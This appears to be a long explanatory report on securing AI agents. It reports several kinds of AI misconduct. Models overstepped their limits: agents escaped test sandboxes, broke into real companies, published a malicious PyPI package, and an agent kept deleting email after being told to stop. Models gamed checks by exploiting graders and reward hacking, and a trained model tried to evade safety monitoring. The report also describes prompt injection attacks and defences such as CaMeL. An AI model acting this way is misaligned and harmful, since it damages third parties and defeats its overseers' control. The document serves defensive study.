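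In July, Opus 5 with the same defences also recorded no successful attacks, in 129 browsing scenarios. This is limited evidence for the possible solution reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, because Anthropic's testers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and nobody had tuned them to beat the new model or its defences. Even for attacks of that kind, no successes in 1,100 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 0.3%.

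In July, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (Willison, 2026), which was a reasonable summary of the tests at the time. By September, Gray Swan had built a stronger version of Shade, its adaptive attacker. Against Opus 5 without the probe, this version succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. These results were due to the improved attacker, as the model had not become weaker since July.

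### A safeguard that made injection easier

Fable 5.1's poor resistance to attacks on coding tasks comes mostly from an older model, usually Opus 4.8, which answers in its place when a classifier flags a request as dangerous hacking or biology. Coding tasks set off the hacking classifier so often that Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests in the first Shade test. Attackers succeeded in 9.77% of those requests and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the stronger test, attacks again succeeded only through the older model, and Fable 5.1 resisted all 2,826 that it handled directly.

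This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks, because the classifier may have passed the more dangerous requests on.

Comparing the two system cards gives better evidence of the harm from switching to an older model. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards. In July, Anthropic ran the first Shade test on Mythos 5 without the switch, and 0.45% of attempts succeeded. In September, it ran the test on Fable 5 with the switch, and 9.70% succeeded. The test itself had probably not become harder, because Claude Sonnet 5, which never handed a request to another model, scored about 0.3% both times. The switch was a safeguard against people using the model to hack, but it left users more exposed to the kind of attack used in the test. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

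Someone had to test the whole product to find this. An alignment researcher who tested only the new model would have missed it, and so would a security engineer who checked only that the classifier blocked hacking requests.

### How faulty training tasks become a security problem

Training can help protect a deployed system, but it can also teach a model to behave like an intruder. Reinforcement learning needs many practice tasks, each with its own software environment and grader. If an environment has a flaw, the model may find it, exploit it to get a high score, and become more likely to look for flaws elsewhere.

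OpenAI found several such cases while investigating a July 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It discovered that it could write files into the environment where the original was stored, copied the answer and received full marks. In another, the instructions asked for a social media post with a particular time stamp, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser ran with administrator privileges, gave itself complete control of the machine and changed the time, and the grader rewarded this as well.

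A security engineer would recognise both holes as ordinary permission errors. The first agent had write access it didn't need, and the second had a browser with far too many privileges. Such errors matter in a normal company if an intruder finds them, but in a training environment they also shape the model that finds them. OpenAI found in its review that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity.

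Anthropic had similar trouble with Fable 5.1. Some practice tasks that involved operating a computer accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and the habit appeared in environments it had not trained on. The company removed the affected tasks from later training runs.

### The 80-environment experiment

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an August 2026 test of how much damage training tasks can do when they let a model cheat. Researchers trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments. Monitoring had caught a model cheating in some of these environments during at least one actual training run, and reviewers had found that cheating was possible in the others.

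Researchers tested the resulting model in simulated security scenarios, some based on the Hugging Face incident and another incident from the UK AI Security Institute's testing. A separate language model made up the result of every action, so no real system was at risk. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems belonging to the developer and to outside companies. In other tests it tampered with its own reward function, tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on building biological weapons, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring in order to cheat.

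The researchers ran the same security scenarios on a version of the model from before this training and on several public Claude models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version matters most, because it shows that the model did not already behave this way. Anthropic concludes that substantial reward hacking in training can lead a model to carry out long series of harmful actions to succeed at a task.

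The experiment supports the claim that this can happen, but it doesn't show how often it does in normal training, where faulty tasks are mixed with sound ones. Some evidence suggests that the effect depends on the details. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone without becoming severely misaligned. The post also summarises a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which cheating on coding tasks did spread to sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Three remedies worked in that study: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as breaking rules.

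One possible explanation for the spread is reward-seeking. OpenAI uses the term for a model that forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. Developers and outside testers have seen several leading models reason explicitly about their graders during training. A reward-seeking model could behave well or badly depending on which it expects to score well. It would be hard to distinguish from a model with good values using ordinary tests.

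Preventing misbehavior through training depends largely on quality control, which is hard to sustain. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic also built a monitor to detect escape attempts during training, and had to adapt it so that the model would not learn to evade it. Security teams monitoring human intruders don't normally have this problem, because their alerts aren't used to train the intruders.

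### Is safety a property of the model?

How safely a model behaves can depend on the instructions and software around it as well as on its weights, although developers often describe the model itself as safe or aligned. As part of its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model attacks systems outside the scope of its task during a hacking exercise. It ran the evaluation with the brief, generic instructions it uses to test research models, and again with the harness and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) from one of its products. With the product's harness and prompt, the rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold.

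OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives neither the underlying rates nor the number of runs. It attributes the harness to ChatGPT in one passage and to Codex, its coding agent, in another. The phrase "could fall" also suggests that some comparisons showed a smaller drop. The harness and the prompt changed together, so nobody can say which had the larger effect. But even if the true effect were only a tenth as large, the software and instructions around the model would have made a bigger difference than most new model versions do.

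There are still serious reasons to build safety into the model itself. Many deployers receive a model's weights, some of them are careless, and they don't always receive the developer's harness as well. Anyone who steals a model, or downloads an open-weight one, can run it without safeguards. Developers also do this to measure a model's full abilities, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were running without OpenAI's production safeguards. A capable model may also defeat the outer layers of protection, as those models did by exploiting an unknown flaw in the software around them. And a system prompt that tells a model to stay within bounds works only if the model has learned to follow instructions, so part of the hundredfold drop comes from training.

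A model's failure rate depends on the task as well as the weights. In Anthropic's July tests without extra defences, attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 in 0.45% of attempts on coding tasks and 29.7% on browsing tasks. Whether an action is harmful can also depend on facts outside the model. A burglar and a tester hired by a server's owner can use identical wording to ask for a way into the server. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company deals with this by offering one model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply and pass Anthropic's checks. Because the underlying model is the same, the difference in what a stranger can do with each comes from the safeguards and the checks.

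The failure rate can be written as p(θ, h, e), where θ is the model's weights, h is the harness and other software around it, and e is the situation, including any attacker. Anthropic's 80-environment experiment changed θ and kept the test scenarios the same, while OpenAI's comparison changed h and kept the model the same. Both changes had large effects, so a claim about safety has to specify all three variables. Evaluators can still call one model safer than another if they compare both in the same harness and against the same attacks. This adds the attacker to Liu's advice to assess model and harness as a pair.

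A good score on a system card is therefore a reason for the refund shop to prefer a model, but it doesn't measure the shop's own agent, because the shop's prompt, tools and attackers differ from those in the developer's tests.

### What training buys

Good training prevents many failures that no attacker causes and no firewall can stop, such as a false announcement that a refund has gone through. Training also stops most of the prompt injections that an agent meets by chance, and makes the rest harder for attackers to find. If an engineer forgets a permission or a classifier fails, a well-trained model may not exploit the gap. In Anthropic's weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 left the outside credentials and files alone in almost 97% of scenarios, even though most of the tasks couldn't be completed without them.

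But engineers can't rely on training to provide any particular level of resistance to an attacker who keeps trying. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Resistance has improved a lot since then, but the stronger Shade still got through at least once in nearly every scenario. Attackers also keep improving after a model is released, while its weights don't change until the developer trains a new version.

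Some 6,000 injection attempts in a public challenge all failed, so training seemed to have made such attacks much harder. In June 2026, Willison still advised against deploying any system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might get through. The shop can follow that advice without changing the model by allowing the refund tool to send money only to the original card.

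## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

Restricting the refund tool to the original card is an access control, a rule that software outside the model enforces. Of all the work in a deployment, building access controls belongs most clearly to security engineers, who have long built them for employees and ordinary programs. In February 2026 an alignment researcher relied on an instruction to restrain an agent that needed an access control, and the agent deleted a large amount of her email.

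### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw to sort email. OpenClaw is an open-source harness that lets a model act as a personal assistant. It runs on the user's computer, in Yue's case a Mac mini, and receives instructions through messaging apps.

Yue had tried this on a small "toy" inbox for weeks, and it had worked well. She then connected the agent to her real inbox, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to her account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

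A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches that limit, the harness compacts it, replacing the older text with a shorter summary so that the session can continue. Here the summary evidently left out the one sentence that mattered. The toy inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction, so Yue could not have learned of this fault from her weeks of success with it. She had taken some care over the agent's other instructions. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already deleted every instruction to be proactive that she could find in its files.

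Yue's screenshot shows the agent preparing to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except messages on a list to keep, and then to keep going until nothing old remained. At 6:00 pm she asked from her phone what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop and not do anything, and finally wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on until she ran to the Mac mini and killed the agent's processes.

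OpenClaw apparently already had a stop command that didn't depend on the model. Its code checked for certain messages and aborted the run when one arrived. Someone on X told Yue that the word "stop" would have worked, and PC Gamer noticed that she had typed several variations but never "stop" alone. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), the version numbered 24 February added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that abort a run. The notes don't mention Yue, but both phrases appear in her screenshot, so the change was probably a response to it. With the longer list, her message at 6:01 should have ended the run.

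Accounts differ on how many emails Yue lost. TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200, Windows Central reports "hundreds", and *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempted deletion.

Afterwards the agent apologised and added a hard rule to its memory that it must get approval before acting. A rule in a memory file may last longer than one in a chat, but it is still text that the model may fail to follow.

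### Why an instruction is not an access control

Instructing an agent not to take an action makes the action less likely, while an access control makes it impossible by the route the control covers. Whatever the model produces, a single action can do no more harm than the most harmful action the surrounding software will carry out. Telling the model to ask first doesn't change which actions the software will carry out. Removing the delete command lowers the maximum harm, and it stays lower after context compaction, a prompt injection or a change of model.

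Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that applies this to company data. Suppose a company uses a prompt to instruct an agent to show each user only the records that user may see. Somebody will eventually persuade the agent to show more. Rittenhouse and Johnson would apply the user's permissions when the software fetches the records, so that the forbidden ones never reach the model. OpenClaw's security guide likewise calls guardrails in a system prompt "soft guidance only" and tells users to rely on tool restrictions, approvals and sandboxing for enforcement.

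Another weakness of prompts is that their writers can't list every bad action in advance. In August 2026 Willison quoted an agent, running on OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6, that had found a flaw in an Australian gym's booking system, which didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent tested this by cancelling the spot of the first person on a waiting list, which moved its user from fourth place to third. Few people would think to forbid that in a prompt, but the gym could have prevented it with one check on its server.

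Rittenhouse and Johnson conclude that "the model is never the control". This is sound advice about where to enforce a limit, but access controls can't ensure that an agent makes the right choice among the actions they allow. The shop's agent has to be able to both grant and refuse refunds, so preventing it from turning away a customer who is owed money still depends on the model, whatever the permission settings.

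### Identity, privileges and credentials

Engineers usually begin by giving the agent its own account. An agent that uses its user's login can reach everything the user can, and its actions are logged under the user's name. With a separate account, an administrator can tell the agent's actions from the user's and cut off the agent's access without locking out the user.

Michael Scott, chief information security officer (CISO) of the data company Immuta, argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026) that an agent deserves less trust than its user, because it may do a task in ways that nobody foresaw when granting the permissions. He would apply the same rule when one agent passes work to another, which should get only the access its part of the task needs.

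The main drawback of separate accounts is the administrative work. Agents don't have the managers and leaving dates that prompt someone to close an employee's account, so ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* recommends giving each agent a named owner and an expiry date.

The next control is least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. It limits the damage from mistakes, injections and stolen keys. In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chat agent, and used them to copy data from more than 700 organisations. Kovalsky points out in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* that the tokens allowed more access than any one of Drift's jobs required.

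Engineers also have to consider permissions together. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker who controls the content can get an agent with all three to send out the data. Removing any one of them prevents this attack.

Strangers' text can make an agent install unwanted software as well as leak data. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on Cline, a coding assistant whose developers used an agent to sort reports that any GitHub user could file. In January 2026 an attacker put an instruction to install a package in the title of a report, then exploited several other flaws to get the package into an official update. The update installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. An agent that only sorts reports doesn't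 need to install software, so its developers can block it from doing so.

Backups also need protection from agents. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS, according to SC Media's *6 ways teams can leverage zero-trust to manage AI agents*. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend backups that nobody can alter, kept in storage to which the agent's credentials don't give it access.

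Least privilege reduces an agent's usefulness more than a separate account does, because somebody has to predict what the agent will need, and the agent will fail at tasks nobody predicted. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat, but only a quarter named explicitly defining what the agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least chosen option. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio blames teams' reluctance to disrupt an agent that has become useful. He says they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but rarely do.

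An attacker may trick an agent into revealing any credential it can read, even a narrow one. Engineers can instead keep the credential in a separate program. The agent sends requests without the credential, and the program checks each request, adds the credential and passes the request on. An attacker who controls the agent can still make requests that the program allows, but can't take the credential and use it elsewhere. Engineers must also build and protect this extra program.

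When one system stores many keys, a single misconfiguration can expose them all. Krebs on Security reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of administration pages for the AI agent OpenClaw exposed to the internet. Through a misconfigured page, an outsider could read every credential the agent used and months of private messages.

### Network limits, approvals and limits on scale

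Most programs can contact any address on the internet by default. Engineers can instead block an agent's outbound traffic except to listed hosts, so that an agent holding private data can't send it to an attacker's server. NVIDIA's NemoClaw software does this for OpenClaw. According to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), NemoClaw intercepts any attempt to reach an unlisted host and lets the operator decide whether to allow it. This means the agent can't browse freely, and someone has to review requests to reach unlisted hosts.

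Blocking unlisted hosts doesn't help if an attacker can collect the data from a listed one. NemoClaw's default list includes GitHub and Telegram, where anyone can open an account. ITPro reports that researchers manipulated agents on GitHub into posting information from private repositories in public comments. A list of permitted hosts that included GitHub would not have stopped this.

When an action is too risky to automate but too useful to forbid, the harness can hold it until a person approves it. Yue had told the agent to wait for approval, but that depended on the model remembering to ask. OpenClaw has an approval step for commands, and it ties each approval to a particular request so that the agent can't get one command approved and run another. In May 2026 both this step and the sandbox were off by default, and the guide calls the lack of approval prompts an intentional choice for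 a single trusted user. If the defaults were the same in February, Yue would have had to turn both on.

The agent must also be unable to switch off the approval step. OpenClaw once kept a list of settings that the agent could not change. According to an advisory in OSV, a public database of software flaws, the developers added new settings without putting all the sensitive ones on the list. A compromised model with access to the configuration tool could therefore change how OpenClaw ran commands or used the network, and the changes could survive a restart. OpenClaw now lists the few settings that an agent may change and blocks changes to the rest. If the developers forget to add a setting to this list, the agent cannot change it, even if it should be able to.

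Approvals take up people's time. If 400 of the shop's 10,000 daily conversations end in a refund and each approval takes two minutes, staff will spend more than 13 hours a day approving refunds. If only one refund in ten exceeds $50, requiring approval only above that amount would cut the work to 80 minutes.

Officials disagree about whether constant human approval is practical. In MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection insists that a person always be involved. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubts that agencies have enough staff for a person to approve every step, and would rely more on narrow privileges and monitoring. ITPro surveyed 800 IT leaders and found that a quarter of organisations required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. People who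 approve requests all day also tend to stop reading them. It therefore seems better to reserve approvals for actions that are rare or hard to reverse, and to use fixed limits for the rest.

A thief who knows about the $50 threshold can request many refunds just below it, so the shop also needs limits on rate and scale. If each action does at most H of harm and the software allows n actions a day, the daily harm is at most nH. With a cap of 600 unapproved refunds a day, each of no more than $50, the shop could lose at most $30,000 a day until somebody noticed. The cap would delay honest customers on an unusually busy day.

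### Logs and a way to stop the agent

Without a log of every action, engineers may not be able to repair the damage from a failure or find its cause, though a log doesn't prevent the first failure. In Help Net Security's survey, 84% of respondents claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access their data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The log should be stored where the agent can't alter it. Logs also create a privacy risk. OpenClaw, for example, keeps transcripts of its sessions on the user's disk, where any program with access to the files can read them.

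The last control is a way to stop the agent that works whatever the model does. OpenClaw's stop phrase worked this way because code recognised it, but users had to know the exact words. A button would be easier to use in a panic. The software behind the button should also be able to cancel the agent's credentials, in case a process survives or the agent has started another one elsewhere. Stopping an agent halfway through a job can leave errors, such as a refund recorded but not paid, and a stop command that is easy to trigger will sometimes interrupt good work. For most agents, a reliable stop is worth these problems.

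### What the controls would have changed for Yue

The table shows the likely effect of each control if it had been the only one in place.

| Control | Likely effect on Yue's inbox |
|---|---|
| Separate identity for the agent | No protection at first, but Yue could have cut off its access from her phone |
| Least privilege | No deletions, because suggesting what to delete requires only permission to read |
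| Credentials outside the agent's environment | No effect if the program holding them accepted requests to delete |
| Outbound traffic blocked by default | No effect, because the agent had to reach the mail service |
| Approval enforced in code | No deletions unless Yue approved them |
| Limit on scale | A small loss, such as 20 emails if the limit were 20 an hour |
| Logs | The same loss, but an exact list of the missing emails |
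| Stop independent of the model | A loss limited to what the agent deleted before Yue's first order to stop |

Read-only access would have been the simplest protection, and it is available in Gmail, which the agent's commands refer to. With it, Yue would have had to delete the emails herself or give the agent more access after reading its suggestions. This would have been a modest inconvenience, but OpenClaw's appeal is that it does such chores for people. The controls that would not have helped here are designed mainly to stop thieves, who played no part in this incident.

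### Keeping instructions apart from data

Text from strangers can still lead an agent to misuse an action it is permitted to take. Several designs reduce this risk by keeping the text away from the model that decides what to do. The best known is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), published in 2025 by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind.

CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to use two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the tools, but never sees what the tools return. A quarantined model reads that material but has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which an agent sends a reminder to someone called Bob, whose address is in a chat channel:

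1. The privileged model writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them out of the privileged model's sight.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. These labels are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name.
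5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy written in code.

Suppose an attacker posts a message in the channel telling the agent to email the company's files to a stranger. The quarantined model may be misled by the message, but the program is already complete and contains no step that emails files. The attacker could still post a false address for Bob. To stop the agent from using it, an engineer can write a policy requiring recipients' addresses to come from a trusted source. That policy would also reject Bob's real address, because it comes from the same channel, so the user would have to supply or confirm it.

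This design might have saved Yue's inbox, even though nobody attacked it. A privileged model asked only for suggestions should write a program without a delete step. The emails could not have crowded out the instruction, however many there were, because that model would never have read them.

The shop would benefit less. CaMeL would stop the courier note from redirecting a refund, but it treats the user's request as trustworthy, which the shop can't do. The shop would still need to restrict refunds to the original card.

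### How much usefulness the separation costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. Their agent completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, so the defence reduced the number of completed tasks by about a twelfth.

Later papers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes performance with CaMeL as comparable to performance without it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that, in a rerun with the policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. The paper also reports that its own design, Randori, comes close to perfect security without reducing the number of completed tasks.

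*ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences, because the privileged model has to write a whole program where an ordinary agent only picks a tool. Differences in the models and in the strictness of the policies probably explain much of the disagreement about how many tasks get completed. A deployer would have to measure speed and task completion on its own work.

False data is harder to stop than false instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that attacks with false data succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its normal policies, but never in a strict mode that also tracks indirect influence. For example, if a program pays an invoice only when an email confirms delivery, whoever wrote the email decides whether the payment happens, even if the amount and account are trustworthy. The paper warns that complete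 policies are much harder to write for a real deployment than for a benchmark.

Some requests defeat the separation. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In the reruns without policy checks, the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained, which let an attacker choose the tools. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independent defences fail on almost the same few cases, and suggests that these cases show a limit of the whole approach. If a user tells an agent to obey a document, software can't determine which of the document's instructions the user would have wanted.

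### Successors to CaMeL

CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so a plan may run for an hour before the interpreter refuses the last step. CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built, checks the whole program before any of it runs. An engineer writes the policy in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually be true. A rule for payments might be

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

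AG means "at every point on every path through the program". The rule requires that whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source. Other rules can require steps in a certain order, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If a program breaks a rule, the checker returns an example of the violation, and the privileged model uses it to write a better program. CaMeLoT's analysis of loops is conservative, so it also blocks some safe programs.

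Other designs use a model to set the limits. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes two, Progent and DRIFT. In Progent, an additional model derives a policy from the user's request and updates it as the agent works, while fixed code enforces the policy. In DRIFT, an additional model plans the agent's steps and checks each action against the plan. With these designs, engineers write fewer policies by hand, but part of the control again depends on a model's judgement.

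Connecting several CaMeL agents can undo each one's protection. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system in which an orchestrating agent got information from a database agent and passed it to a notification agent. They hid in the database an instruction to email the data to an outsider, then asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The orchestrator correctly handled the summary as untrusted data, but placed it inside its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to the outsider.

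Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, uses separate channels for instructions and data when one agent calls another. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The small gap between the last two figures may understate the weakness at the boundary between agents, since an attacker who knew how the agents were connected could target it deliberately. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks than an undefended system, but the loss tended to shrink as models improved and was modest for the strongest ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without data policies, which could reduce task completion further.

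## Testing a model without letting the test do harm

When developers test a new model for dangerous abilities, they remove some of the protections that a deployed agent would have. To find out how well a model can hack, Anthropic switches off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests, tells the model to break into a computer, and lets it work for many hours. In 2026, models under test at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked companies and people who had nothing to do with the tests.

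### Why a test can be dangerous

Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises. The tester hides a secret, called the flag, on a machine in a simulated network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company has run such exercises since February 2025 and that outside partners built some of them. The models keep their safety training during these exercises.

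A good test of this kind is nearly the opposite of a safe deployment, because the choices that improve the measurement also make a hole in the test environment more dangerous. The challenge is hard and open-ended, so the model succeeds by persisting and by trying routes that nobody suggested. Researchers make the network realistic so that the results apply outside the laboratory. They may also repeat an exercise thousands of times, which gives even rare misconduct many chances to occur. Anthropic admits that an exercise can look low-risk because everything inside it is fictional. But the agent can still do real damage if it has a way out.

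Whoever designs the challenge and interprets the result needs to understand models. Checking which outside addresses the test machines can reach, and making sure someone notices if a model reaches one, is ordinary security work. Anthropic made a large effort to improve security in spring 2026 but overlooked evaluations, especially those in partners' environments.

### Four incidents in seven runs

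Anthropic started looking for such failures after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July 2026, that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had found three incidents across six runs, all in exercises from a partner called Irregular. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations Claude had broken into, and neither had noticed the break-in.

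The review relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and it missed some. In August, while collecting material for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic's assessment of 9 September, the scan found the same four incidents, which spanned seven runs, and nothing else as severe.

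In all four exercises, Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompts also did not limit where the model could look for the flag.

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions against the intended target, it searched more widely and found a real company with nearly the same name. It broke in, downloaded user records and deleted an account. Four runs attacked this company, and in July Anthropic judged this incident's impact the most serious of the three.

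Claude Mythos 5 found a document in the simulated network with instructions for staff to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. No such package existed, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name. It needed an email address to register, and at one point it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number so that it could open an email account, but eventually it found a free email service that worked. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One of these companies leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

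An unreleased research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, lost access to its target machine when the environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet. It used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether that internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. The model then broke into an unrelated company's systems, mistaking them for another contestant's exercise. It stopped several hundred actions later, when it recognised that the company was real.

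In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer do the task, and tried to end the run. The command failed because of an error in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also broke into a third party's machine, collected further credentials and read one person's private information.

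### How the diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The exercise was to attack, and Anthropic had told the models that there was no internet, so they treated whatever they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three models known to be involved at the time, had stopped without prompting.

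By the end of August Anthropic was blaming both operational security and alignment, and in September it published the evidence. It described two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence selectively to justify a course of action. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that in July it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said.

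Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. To check whether it could have recognised that they were real, researchers showed each result of its actions to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real system. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real only three times, or about 1% of the time. So Mythos 5 could usually recognise the evidence when shown it separately, but rarely did so while working on the task.

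The researchers also interrupted the transcript at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publish the package, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. That figure fell to about 15% within 200 actions and was near zero when the model published the package, although by then it had seen more evidence that the internet was real. The model admitted possible harm 27% of the time, instead of 13%, when the researchers described its answer as a private note that its operators would not read.

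Resampling, unlike questioning, does not depend on the model giving an honest account of itself. Researchers restart the model from a chosen point in the transcript, change part of what it has just read, and see whether it acts differently. When they gave Mythos 5 stronger signs of a real internet just before it committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, as it had without the change. This result is the strongest evidence against the July explanation, because if a false belief had caused the attack, weakening the belief should have made the attack less likely.

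Only blunt statements worked. When researchers added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. A reminder to leave alone everything outside the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time three turns later. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity overrides what it has been told.

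Interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal activity, gave weaker evidence. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these one tool produced a description suggesting the environment was real. The tool sometimes produces false descriptions, so Anthropic treats this result as a hint. The case for biased reasoning would be nearly as strong without this evidence.

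The same methods showed a different fault in Opus 4.7, which assumed that it was allowed to target anything it could reach. When researchers asked whether its target was a real company, it answered yes 89% of the time, and 75% of the time it said it had permission for the access. When they asked who had granted the permission, it always answered that it had none. Further evidence that the company was real did not change its behavior, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it interacted with the site from about 69% to 23%.

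The research model's decision to stop was mostly luck. Researchers restarted it from the point where it had recognised the real company and let it take up to ten more actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of these replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have needed about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of stopping and about 530 to reach 95%. The chances may well not be independent, in which case, as Anthropic points out, it might have carried on indefinitely.

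Anthropic found no single cause in training for the model's misconduct, but it now says that removing one kind of task was a mistake that probably contributed. Some early practice tasks had a legitimate obstacle that made success impossible, and they rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Weak evidence suggested that these tasks made the model lazy, so Anthropic trained Mythos 5 both with and without them. Its staff found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic chose that version even though it did slightly worse on alignment tests, a difference within the normal variation between training runs. Network engineers could not have prevented this mistake, and more careful training would still have left the internet connection open.

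### Repeating the behaviour in simulation

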